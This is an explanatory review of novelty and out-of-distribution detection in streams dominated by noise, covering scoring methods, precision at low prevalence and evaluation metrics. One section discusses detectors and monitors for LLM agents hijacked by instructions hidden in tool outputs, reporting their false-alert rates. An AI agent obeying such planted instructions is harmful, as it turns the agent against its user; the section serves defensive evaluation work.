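# Out-of-distribution and novelty detection in streams made up mostly of noise

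## What a noise-dominated stream is and what standard detectors assume about it

Novelty detection means flagging inputs that do not resemble the data used to build a system. Out-of-distribution detection is a closely related task in machine learning, in which a detector flags inputs that belong to none of a classifier's fixed classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier for cats and dogs. Researchers have mostly designed and tested such detectors for streams in which nearly every input is a clean, known case. In many real streams, however, most inputs are useless, and the few worth finding are both new and rare.

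*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) calls test data in-distribution when inputs X and labels Y have the same joint distribution as in training, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The distribution can change in two ways. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but their relation to the labels stays the same, as when a dog wears a raincoat but is still a dog. Under semantic shift, that relation changes, typically because a new class appears, such as foxes.

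Sources define these terms differently. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use "novelty detection" for new patterns in a familiar setting, such as a new species, and "out-of-distribution detection" for inputs from entirely unfamiliar contexts. A tutorial by RBC Borealis, the research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada, puts more emphasis on the available data. It describes anomaly and novelty detection as starting from a clean set of normal examples, and outlier detection as starting from a single unlabelled set that already contains outliers. A stream made up mostly of noise does not by itself provide the clean set that anomaly and novelty detection require.

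None of these definitions depends on whether anyone wants to see the input. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) treats that as a separate quantity, because "not all novel items are of interest". The framework gives each task a dissimilarity function, which measures how far a state is from everything experienced so far, and a regret function, which measures how much worse an agent does than the best possible agent. In the paper's tests on CartPole, a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright, moderate changes to gravity or the pole's length made the world novel without harming a near-optimal controller's performance, while a sideways force on the cart did harm it.

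### Streams of this kind

A stream is a sequence of inputs that a system must judge as they arrive. Noise, or irrelevant input, is input that nobody needs to act on, whether or not its kind has appeared before. The survey *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) also distinguishes anomalies from noise by whether they interest the analyst.

Particle physics has perhaps the most extreme case. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, the first filter of the CMS experiment keeps 100,000 of the 40 million events it receives each second and has 3.8 microseconds to decide on each one, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025).

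The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile sent out 800,000 alerts about changes in the sky on its first night of alerts in February 2026, according to UW News' *Rubin Observatory launches real-time monitoring of the sky with thousands of alerts* (2026). Groff and Suter (2026), in *NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory launches real-time discovery machine*, expect that to grow to 7 million a night. An astronomer looking for one rare type of explosion needs almost none of them.

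Motion-triggered wildlife cameras are a slower example. Snapshot Serengeti, a labelled collection from 225 sites in Tanzania, holds over 7 million images. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) points out that such cameras encounter new species, activities and imaging conditions, but *GreenCrossingAI* (2025) notes that often most of the pictures show no significant activity.

### The stream as a mixture

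One formula covers all three examples. Each input comes from one of three sources:

$$P = a\,P_{\text{noise}} + b\,P_{\text{known}} + e\,P_{\text{new}}, \qquad a + b + e = 1$$

Here P_noise is the distribution of irrelevant inputs, P_known is the distribution of cases the system is meant to recognise, and P_new is the distribution of relevant novel cases, meaning new kinds of input that someone would want to see. In a noise-dominated stream, a is large and e is tiny.

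The running example is a stream of 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 900,000 are noise (a = 0.9), 99,900 are known cases (b = 0.0999) and 100 are relevant and novel (e = 0.0001). The prevalence of the cases worth finding is therefore one in 10,000.

The research literature usually models incoming data as a mixture of two sources. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022) writes the data that a deployed model receives as (1 − π)P_in + πP_out, where π is the out-of-distribution share. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) adds a third source, which consists of known classes under changed conditions. In one of its experiments, 40% of the data were ordinary images of known classes, 50% were images of known classes with random pixel noise added, and 10% came from new classes. Neither formula has a separate term for worthless inputs that belong to no known class.

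What happens when three sources have to fit into two boxes depends on where the noise goes.

**Familiar noise.** The noise can itself serve as the normal class, which would make π just 0.0001 in the running example. The CMS experiment takes this approach with AXOL1TL and CICADA, two anomaly detectors in its first filter. It trains both on "zero bias" data, events that a random trigger collects without preference for any kind of physics. *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (2026) explains that the normal class is therefore whatever the collider ordinarily produces, and a high score marks a departure from it. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that the two detectors selected more than four billion events for storage in 2024. The events that only they collected took up less than one percent of the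 filter's total output rate. The next step is to search those events for new signatures, so their contents are still unknown.

**Foreign noise.** Often the normal class consists only of the known classes, and the noise lies outside it. A species classifier, for example, has no class for an empty frame. In the running example, π is then 0.9001, because the noise counts as out-of-distribution along with the discoveries. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would raise 900,100 alerts a day, of which 100 would be worth reading.

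**Open-ended noise.** The obvious fix, adding the noise to the reference set (the stored examples of normal inputs), fails to the extent that new kinds of noise keep appearing. *SNAD* (Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in archives of the Zwicky Transient Facility, a sky survey in California. The paper separates outliers, which an algorithm flags as statistically odd, from anomalies, which interest a scientist. In one of the team's studies, 68% of the outliers were bogus, caused by faults in the images or the processing. These faults are too varied and too scattered across the data for anyone to reject them all at once. The paper also stresses that what counts as an anomaly depends on the expert and the task. A flare on a small red star, for example, is a well-known event but a good find for somebody compiling flares.

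### How the standard scores work

A detector gives each input a novelty score, where a higher number means less resemblance to the reference data. Papers often define the score as a measure of confidence instead, which reverses the sign. Under the novelty convention, six scores cover most of the field.

The oldest of the deep-learning scores uses the classifier's own confidence. A classifier produces one raw number f_k(x), called a logit, for each class k, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that sum to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, take the highest probability and treat a low value as a sign of novelty:

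$$s(x) = -\max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

A classifier's confidence alone is a poor guide to whether an input is out of distribution. One handwritten-digit classifier gave random pixel noise an average confidence of 91%. Confidence works as a detection score only because known inputs tend to get even higher values.

The energy score starts from the same logits and skips the division:

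$$s(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

T is a constant, usually 1. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall size, which carries information. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier gave a CIFAR-10 photograph a softmax confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, far enough apart to distinguish them. The energy score is still widely used, according to *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

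Distance scores look one step earlier, at the features φ(x), the list of numbers that the network computes just before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean μ_c of each known class and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes, and then measure the distance to the nearest mean:

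$$s(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the known data vary little. It assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on real features and rejected it. Their own method doesn't need it. They scale the features to unit length and use the stored training data as the reference set, scoring each input by its distance to the k-th closest training example, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10.

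Two further scores need no class labels. A likelihood score fits a probability model p to the normal data and uses −log p(x), so improbable inputs score high. But *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that some image models gave out-of-distribution data a higher likelihood than their training data.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it, and a reconstruction score is the error in the rebuilt copy. CICADA uses this kind of score and reads the energy deposits in the CMS detector as an 18 × 14 image. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) explains that CICADA's network is deliberately made to generalise badly, so that events unlike its training data have larger errors. RBC Borealis warns that an autoencoder that rebuilds normal inputs well may also rebuild foreign ones well, especially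 when the foreign ones are simpler.

All six formulas use only the input and the reference data (or a model fitted to them). None includes a term for whether the input matters, which Boult and colleagues handle through regret.

### Thresholds and measures

A detector raises an alert when an input's score is above a threshold. The usual method for setting the threshold is to run the detector on held-out known inputs and choose the value that lets 95% of them pass without an alert. Sun and colleagues consider it an advantage that this method needs no examples of unknown inputs. In the running example, a detector built on the known classes will raise an alert on about 5% of the 99,900 known cases, or 4,995 a day. The method doesn't limit how many of the 900,000 noise inputs also raise alerts.

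Three measures recur in the results:

- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of sought cases that raise an alert.
- The false-positive rate is the share of inputs not being sought that raise an alert.
- AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, is the probability that a random sought case scores above a random other input. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%.

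None of the three depends on how common the target cases are, but precision, the share of alerts that are correct, does. Hendrycks and Gimpel cautioned that AUROC is not ideal when one group far outnumbers the other.

Published numbers are also easy to misread because papers differ on which group counts as "positive". Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, count known images as positives. Their method, ODIN, reached a false-positive rate of 4.3% at a true-positive rate of 95%, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and another image collection as the foreign data. In the terms defined above, which treat foreign images as the cases to find, that is a recall of 95.7% at a false-positive rate of 5%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, count out-of-distribution images as positives, so their false-positive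 rate is the share of known images that raise a false alert. AUROC is the same under either convention.

### What the benchmarks contain

OpenOOD v1.5, a widely used benchmark for out-of-distribution detection, reports results for nearly 40 methods. Every test image is labeled either in-distribution or out-of-distribution. A "full-spectrum" version adds images of known classes with an altered appearance, such as blurred photographs, and labels them in-distribution.

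The items to be detected make up a far larger share of the benchmark than of a noisy stream. With ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the benchmark mixes 45,000 known images with 49,000 others in one test and 5,879 in another, so the images to be detected make up 52% and 12% of the total. In the image and text tests of Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose procedure later studies copied, the share ranges from 4.5% to 80%. Even 4.5% is 450 times the prevalence in the running example.

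The choice of foreign images matters more than the proportions. Sun and colleagues say these images are commonly drawn from "an irrelevant distribution" that shares no classes with the known data. For CIFAR-10, OpenOOD uses handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery, among others. Someone running a ten-class photo classifier would presumably consider a picture of a texture to be noise, but the benchmark counts flagging it as a success.

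Techapanurak and Okatani (2021), in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, treat detecting irrelevant inputs and detecting novel classes as separate goals. An example of an irrelevant input is a photo of a sofa given to a phone app that identifies dog breeds, which the app should reject. An example of a novel class is a rare insect shown to a system meant to cover every insect on earth, which should learn the new class. They observed that most studies test only the detection of irrelevant inputs.

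They then ran the two tests separately, and the results differed. For irrelevant inputs, they trained a network on one of five collections (dogs, seedlings, food, birds, cars) and used the other four as foreign data. With pre-trained networks, every method scored close to the maximum, and the Mahalanobis distance was among the slightly better ones. For novel classes, they trained on 20 dog breeds and held back five. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 78.7% at best, compared with 88.7% for plain softmax confidence and 94.1% for a method that compares the directions of feature vectors. Good results on irrelevant inputs, such as sofas, are therefore weak evidence that a method will detect novel classes, such as new breeds. They left the further task of telling the two apart in the same stream to a future study "for the sake of simplicity".

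## Why most alerts are false when relevant cases are rare

Precision depends on how common relevant cases are, so a detector that does well on a benchmark where half the images are out-of-distribution can still be nearly useless on a stream where one input in 10,000 is worth finding.

### The precision formula

Suppose that N inputs arrive and that a share π of them are sought cases. The detector raises alerts on πN × TPR of these, where TPR is its recall. It also raises alerts on (1 − π)N × FPR of the remaining inputs, where FPR is its false-positive rate. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

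$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

In the running example, π is 0.0001. A detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate finds 95 of the day's 100 relevant novel cases. It also raises 49,995 false alerts, which is 5% of the other 999,900 inputs. Its precision is 95/50,090, or 0.19%, so a reviewer has to open about 527 alerts for each useful one.

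Most people expect a much larger share of alerts to be correct, because error rates of 5% seem to mean that an alert is right 95% of the time. They are committing the base-rate fallacy, which is judging how likely an alert is to be correct from the detector's error rates alone, ignoring how rare the relevant cases are. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, trace the name to a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel.

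The same formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a relevant input than an irrelevant one. In the example it is 95/5, or 19. But the odds that a random input is relevant are 1 to 9,999, so the ratio would have to be 9,999 for half the alerts to be correct. At 95% recall, that means a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,500. Even 10% precision would require a rate of about 1 in 1,170.

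*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this bound to the tools US courts use to predict violent offences by defendants awaiting trial. If 3% of defendants are re-arrested for violence, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of 32 to be right half the time. Current tools have ratios of about 2 to 6, according to published evidence. Pollanen also proves that recalibration can't close this gap, because any strictly increasing transformation of a score leaves the same inputs above the matching threshold, so recall and the false-positive rate don't change. Turning novelty scores into well-calibrated probabilities therefore makes them easier to interpret but no better at separating relevant cases from the rest. Raising the threshold tends to lower recall, and it can improve precision only if relevant cases are more concentrated among the highest scores.

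### One detector with three different precisions

It is tempting to treat precision as a property of the detector, something to measure once and then assume on new data. Huang and colleagues could test that assumption because they had an independent record of which detections were real. Their detector searched the prices of S&P 500 futures for the jumps that follow US economic announcements. It accepted a candidate time when the price move over two minutes exceeded ten times the standard deviation of one-second moves. They ran it on three pools of candidates:

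| Candidate times | Number | Share with a real announcement | False share of detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting dates | 140 | 100% | 0% |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs reports) | 200 | 82% | 9.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month (inflation reports) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 81.7% |

The measured precision in the third pool was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% given by the precision formula. Averaging the precision in the first two pools would have predicted 95.5%.

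A bug made the detector compare a two-minute move with one-second volatility without rescaling, so it accepted 36.1% of ordinary price movements. Validation on the Federal Reserve dates could not have exposed this, because every candidate there was a real event and false alerts were impossible. The formula's prediction succeeded, but it used the recall measured in each pool. By the paper's counts, recall was 90% on the Federal Reserve dates and only about two-thirds in the other two pools, so recall doesn't necessarily carry over to new data either.

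The false detections also distorted later analysis. After quality checks, they made up 61% of the data set. The detector's acceptance rule also gave them a price pattern of their own, which made the market's early reaction to announcements look larger than it was under one statistic and smaller under another. Anyone who builds a catalogue of discoveries from unreviewed alerts faces the same problem and can't assume that the false entries only weaken a real effect.

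### Why AUROC does not reflect rarity

AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random relevant case higher than a random irrelevant input, so it doesn't depend on how common relevant cases are. If a stream had a thousand times as much noise of the same kind, AUROC would stay the same, but precision, the share of alerts that are relevant, would fall sharply.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expresses AUROC as one minus the average false-positive rate when the threshold is set at each sought case's score in turn. So even with an AUROC of 99%, on average 1% of the other inputs score above a sought case, which is 9,999 inputs in the running example.

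Two detectors with the same AUROC can also rank inputs very differently. If one detector puts 99 of the 100 relevant cases at the top and the last one at the bottom, and another puts all 100 directly below the same 9,999 noise inputs, both have an AUROC of 99%. The first can find 99 relevant cases with no false alerts, while the second never gets above a precision of 1%.

A precision-recall curve shows the difference between the two detectors. It plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. The area under the curve (AUPRC) is roughly the average of the precision values measured each time another relevant case is found. The first detector has an AUPRC of 99% and the second about 0.5%.

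Researchers disagree about whether AUPRC should replace AUROC when sought cases are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made an influential case for precision-recall plots in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They gave a small example of a classifier with 60% recall and a 40% false-positive rate. Its precision fell from 60% on 10 positive and 10 negative items to 33% on 5 positive and 15 negative items, although its recall, false-positive rate and accuracy stayed the same. They argued that people looking at a ROC plot, the curve behind AUROC, are likely to misjudge how reliable the predictions will be.

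In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) see stability as AUROC's main advantage. They simulated classifiers on 10,000 items with positive-to-negative ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99. For a classifier of given skill, AUROC stayed constant across these ratios but AUPRC changed drastically, and neither subtracting nor dividing by the random baseline corrected for this. AUPRCs from different data sets are therefore hard to compare. For users who care mainly about the highest scores, they recommend a partial AUROC, restricted for example to false-positive rates below 10%. That limit is much too loose for the running example, where it would allow 99,990 false alerts.

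The two measures also give different weight to improvements. McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting a ranking mistake between neighbouring items raises AUROC by the same amount wherever it occurs, but raises AUPRC more when it occurs near the top. They conclude that rarity alone is no reason to prefer AUPRC. They recommend AUROC for cancer screening, where a missed case is very harmful, and AUPRC for choosing a few molecules to send to expensive laboratory tests. They also warn that AUPRC can give more weight to improvements in groups where the sought cases are more common. This might be a problem for a set of wildlife cameras if new species appeared much more often at some sites than at others.

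A measured precision-recall curve is also an imprecise estimate of the true one when samples are small and the imbalance is strong, which is when people most often recommend using it (*Resolving power*, 2023).

The two camps agree on the mathematics and disagree mostly about what the metric is for. A noisy stream with a few reviewers resembles the molecule problem, because nobody will look beyond the top of the ranking. This favours precision-based measures, but Richardson and colleagues' objection still holds, so any such figure should be reported with the prevalence.

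### Detectors of hijacked AI agents

AI agents built on language models call tools, such as an email client or a payment service, and an attacker can redirect an agent by hiding instructions in what a tool returns. Several research groups have built detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls and flag hijacked sessions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Nobody knows the real share, but successful hijacks are probably a small part of ordinary traffic.

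Their own tests used AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions, with 831 attacked and 825 harmless sessions in the test set. They set each trained detector's threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. One detector, a logistic regression on the tools an agent used and how it behaved, had an AUROC of 87.9%. It flagged 77.1% of attacked and 19.2% of harmless sessions, a precision of about 80% on the test set. If only 2% of sessions were attacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were attacked, its precision would be 0.4%. A recurrent neural network that processes the tool calls in order had an AUROC of 93.6%, but three-quarters of its alerts would still be false at 2% prevalence.

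The kind of harmless session affected precision about as much as prevalence did. The regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At 2% prevalence, its precision is 11.7% if all harmless sessions are ordinary and 3.9% if all are hard negatives. Cutting prevalence from 2% to about 0.6% would reduce precision by the same amount. In a noise-dominated stream, most negatives are noise, which detectors may flag far more often than known inputs.

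Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, a second benchmark, the detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance. AlignmentCheck was not trained on either benchmark and reached an AUROC of 93.0% with Llama 3.3 70B and 93.4% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

At 2% prevalence, however, the monitor's built-in decision rule would have a precision of 9.6% with Llama and 32.0% with Claude. The two versions had almost the same AUROC, but the Llama version flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions and the Claude version only 3.8%. The 32.0% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 20.3% to 59.1%, because AgentDojo provided only 392 harmless sessions. On AgentDrift, the Claude version flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions, and its precision at 2% prevalence would be 5.4%.

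### AI-generated images and failing agents

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can differ greatly in precision, the share of their alerts that are correct, when relevant cases are rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble that combines five scores. On 1,000 real and 1,000 generated faces, both were 94.7% accurate. The single detector missed more generated faces but flagged only 0.7% of the real ones, against 6.6% for the ensemble. If 1% of images were generated, precision would be 56.5% for the single detector and 12.8% for the ensemble. If 0.1% were generated, it would be 11.4% and 1.4%.

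The single detector's advantage depends on very little data, since 0.7% of 1,000 images is seven. The real and generated faces also had different JPEG compression, which may have helped the detectors tell them apart. On a second collection of 80 screenshots, neither system did measurably better than chance. The comparison shows how strongly false positives affect precision, but it is weak evidence of how well either system would work in practice.

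*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested a detector closer to a standard novelty detector. It learns what normal looks like from an AI agent's successful runs, then scores each new run by how far the agent's internal activations and text are from those runs and by whether a tool returned an error. With a threshold that let it flag 10% of successful runs, the detector had 63.2% recall and 97.8% precision on a test set where 87% of runs were failures. If only 5% of runs failed, precision would be 25%, and if 1% failed, it would be 6%. A stricter threshold that flags 5% of successful runs would raise precision to 38% and 10% respectively, but lower recall to 57.6%.

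The published error rates also give each detector's likelihood ratio and its precision at the prevalence of the running example:

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 1% prevalence | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agents, logistic regression (Abbasi and colleagues) | 77.1% | 19.2% | 4 | 3.9% | 0.04% |
| Hijacked agents, recurrent network (Abbasi and colleagues) | 68.2% | 4.5% | 15 | 13% | 0.15% |
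| AlignmentCheck with Claude, on AgentDojo (Abbasi and colleagues) | 88.3% | 3.8% | 23 | 19% | 0.23% |
| Generated images, single detector (Singh and colleagues) | 90.1% | 0.7% | 129 | 57% | 1.3% |
| Generated images, ensemble (Singh and colleagues) | 96.0% | 6.6% | 15 | 13% | 0.15% |
| Failing agents, combined score (Naagarajan and Streif) | 63.2% | 10% | 6 | 6.0% | 0.06% |

The best ratio is 129, but reaching 50% precision when 1 case in 10,000 is relevant requires a ratio of 9,999. These detectors were built for other tasks, so the last column only illustrates the size of the gap.

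A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the running example, only 0.19% of alerts are relevant, but an alert is still 19 times as likely to be relevant as a random input, and reviewing 50,090 alerts is much less work than reviewing a million inputs. That may still be far more than a team can manage, which is one reason to filter in two stages. A detector that uses little compute screens every input, and a more accurate one then checks its alerts.

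### How to measure a detector for such a stream

*Prioritizing the Essential* (Gaudreault and Branco, 2025) reports that there is no agreed way to evaluate novelty detection on streams, but recent work on rare events suggests several practical measures.

The simplest measure is precision at the prevalence expected in use. The test set can contain as many sought cases as the evaluators can find, because they use it only to estimate recall and the false-positive rate. They then put those two rates into the precision formula with a realistic π, or with several values if nobody knows the true one. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, scores monitors this way. The method assumes that both the sought cases and the other inputs in the test set resemble those in the real stream.

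The same correction works for a whole ranking. Abbasi and colleagues use a form of average precision in which every precision value is recalculated for the chosen prevalence:

$$\text{average precision at } \pi = \sum_k (\text{TPR}_k - \text{TPR}_{k-1})\,\text{precision}_k(\pi)$$

Here k indexes the thresholds from strictest to loosest. For the study's logistic regression, the result is 52.3% at a prevalence of 10%, 23.2% at 2% and 15.6% at 1%. An earlier version of the study discarded attacks until the test set had the desired prevalence, which wasted data and made the uncertainty interval at 2% prevalence 2.46 times as wide.

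Alerts per 1,000 inputs measure the workload:

$$1000\,[\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}]$$

At 2% prevalence, the regression would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions and the recurrent network 58. The detector in the running example raises 50. When relevant cases are very rare, nearly all alerts are false, so the fraction of sessions that raise an alert is almost the same as the false-positive rate. An operator can estimate that rate on the real stream by counting alerts, without labelling anything.

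Recall at a fixed review budget is probably the most useful measure for a team with limited time. Suppose reviewers can examine 500 alerts a day, and the threshold is set to produce that many. If those alerts include 40 of the 100 relevant cases, recall is 40% and precision is 8%. Because the number of alerts is fixed, a detector with higher recall always has higher precision too. Even a perfect ranking would have a precision of only 20%, since there are only 100 cases to find. Naagarajan and Streif likewise advise setting the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle. False discovery rate procedures start instead from the share of false alerts that users will accept.

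None of these figures means much without a description of the negatives. The overall false-positive rate is an average over the different kinds of input that nobody is seeking, weighted by how common each kind is:

$$\text{FPR} = \sum_j w_j\,\text{FPR}_j$$

The weights w_j add up to one. In the running example, noise has a weight of 0.9 and known cases 0.1, so a false-positive rate measured only on known cases covers a tenth of the negatives. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting the rate separately for each kind of negative.

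The test also needs enough negatives. In the same study, a classifier that read the full text of each session raised no false alerts on AgentDrift's 825 harmless sessions. Its false-positive rate is therefore probably below about 0.4%, but not necessarily zero. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a rate of 0.4% would still mean a precision under 2%. A test would need about 31,500 negatives without a single false alert to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,500.

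### The cost of estimating recall

Reviewers can estimate precision with fairly little work by labeling a random sample of the alerts. Recall is harder to estimate because it also depends on the relevant cases that raised no alert, and nobody knows which cases those are.

The direct way to measure recall is to label random inputs from the stream. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a team has to label 30,000 inputs to find three relevant ones on average. At ten seconds each, that takes 83 hours, with a 5% chance of finding none. Even if the detector flagged all three, its true recall could plausibly be as low as 37%. Measuring a recall near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 96 relevant cases, or 960,000 labels, which is almost a full day of the stream.

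Finding missed cases takes a lot of labelling, even if a team looks only at inputs that raised no alert. In the running example, the detector misses five relevant cases among 949,910 such inputs, or about one in 190,000. A team would have to label about 570,000 of them to expect to find three misses. A better detector would miss fewer cases, so finding them would take even more labelling. Focusing on inputs that scored just below the threshold takes less labelling, but it helps only if the missed cases have scores close to the threshold.

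An independent record of relevant cases makes most of this work unnecessary. Huang and colleagues could calculate recall because government agencies publish the dates of their announcements. Few streams come with such a list. Without one, evaluators can plant examples of a rare kind that the detector has never seen and count how many raise alerts. This gives a usable estimate of recall for the planted kind, but the detector may do much worse on kinds that nobody thought to plant.

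## Why novelty scores rank noise as high as relevant novelty

So far, the running example has assumed that the detector flags 5% of both known cases and noise. That is optimistic, because noise from outside the known classes can score far above a threshold set on known inputs. Suppose instead that the detector flags 5% of the known cases, 80% of the noise and 95% of the relevant novel cases. A day's alerts then consist of 4,995 known cases, 720,000 noise inputs and 95 relevant novel cases, about 725,000 in total. Roughly one alert in 7,600 is relevant, which is barely better than the one in 10,000 expected from picking inputs at random.

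### Novelty and relevance

Novelty scores measure unfamiliarity or a classifier's uncertainty, but a reviewer wants to know how likely the input is to be relevant. If p stands for the density of each source in the stream's mixture, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{relevant} \mid x) = \frac{e\,p_{\text{new}}(x)}{a\,p_{\text{noise}}(x) + b\,p_{\text{known}}(x) + e\,p_{\text{new}}(x)}$$

A detector built on the known classes has information only about their density, p_known. This density is low for both a smudge on a camera lens and an unknown species, so both look novel. Even a perfect estimate of the probability that an input is out-of-distribution would be close to 1 for both.

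A better score can't solve this problem if it uses only the input and the reference data. Two astronomers might use the same novelty detector with the same reference set. One wants stellar flares and treats asteroids as noise, and the other does the reverse. The detector ranks the inputs identically for both. If a random flare outscores a random asteroid 70% of the time, the first astronomer gets an AUROC of 70% and the second gets 30%, and the two average 50% for any score.

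If the noise is varied enough, raising the threshold can even lower precision. As an illustration, suppose all scores follow normal distributions. Known cases have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, relevant novel cases a mean of 3.29 and a standard deviation of 1, and noise a mean of 4.17 and a standard deviation of 3. These values reproduce the rates of 5%, 95% and 80% at a threshold of 1.64:

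| Threshold | Relevant cases flagged | Noise inputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 95 | 720,000 | 0.013% |
| 3.29 | 50 | 554,000 | 0.009% |
| 5.00 | 4 | 352,000 | 0.001% |

At the strictest threshold, reviewers would do better picking inputs at random, because of the spread of the noise. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1 and the detector still flagged 80% of it at the lowest threshold, raising the threshold to 5 would improve precision about sixfold, to 0.08%.

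### The "wrong questions" argument

The standard scores may not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that distance scores measure how far an input's features are from the training features, and that confidence scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label fits. Either score can give the wrong result for an input from a new class.

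Distance scores fail when the classifier has not learned the features that would set the new class apart. A network can learn to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Li and colleagues trained such a network to 95% accuracy and tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

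Even when a network has features that distinguish novel inputs, a distance score can obscure them by including hundreds of irrelevant ones. In tests on four networks trained on ImageNet, using examples of the out-of-distribution images to choose a small set of feature directions improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. A real detector would not have those examples, and the best directions for one out-of-distribution dataset made detection worse on others.

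The paper also uses an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on both known and foreign features, to estimate the best result that any feature-based method could achieve. The oracle still made errors on difficult collections, and the paper calls these errors irreducible. That is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

Confidence scores have a different weakness, because they measure uncertainty about the label rather than whether the input is new. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label fits and the classifier's confidence is low even though the photographs are in-distribution. The AUROC for telling these photographs from images of new classes was only about 60%. The opposite error also occurs, as when one small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it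 did real trucks.

Across 14 image models and three foreign collections, softmax confidence missed an average of 66.5% of foreign images when the threshold was set to pass 95% of known ones. In a language test, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another missed 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from an unfamiliar source, so it flagged foreign pairs about as often as known ones.

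The size of the problem varies widely, however. Softmax confidence with a small network missed 83% of images in the hardest collection, while the best score with the largest network missed 33% of the texture images. The scores are unreliable for new classes but still carry some information.

### The remedies that Li and colleagues tested

Combining distance and confidence scores helped on texture images but did not help consistently elsewhere. If known and foreign inputs have the same features, neither score can separate them.

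Outlier exposure trains the classifier to assign equal probabilities to all known classes when it is shown images from outside those classes. In Li and colleagues' test, this improved the detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which looked unlike the training outliers. It also cut accuracy on known classes under changed conditions by more than 10%.

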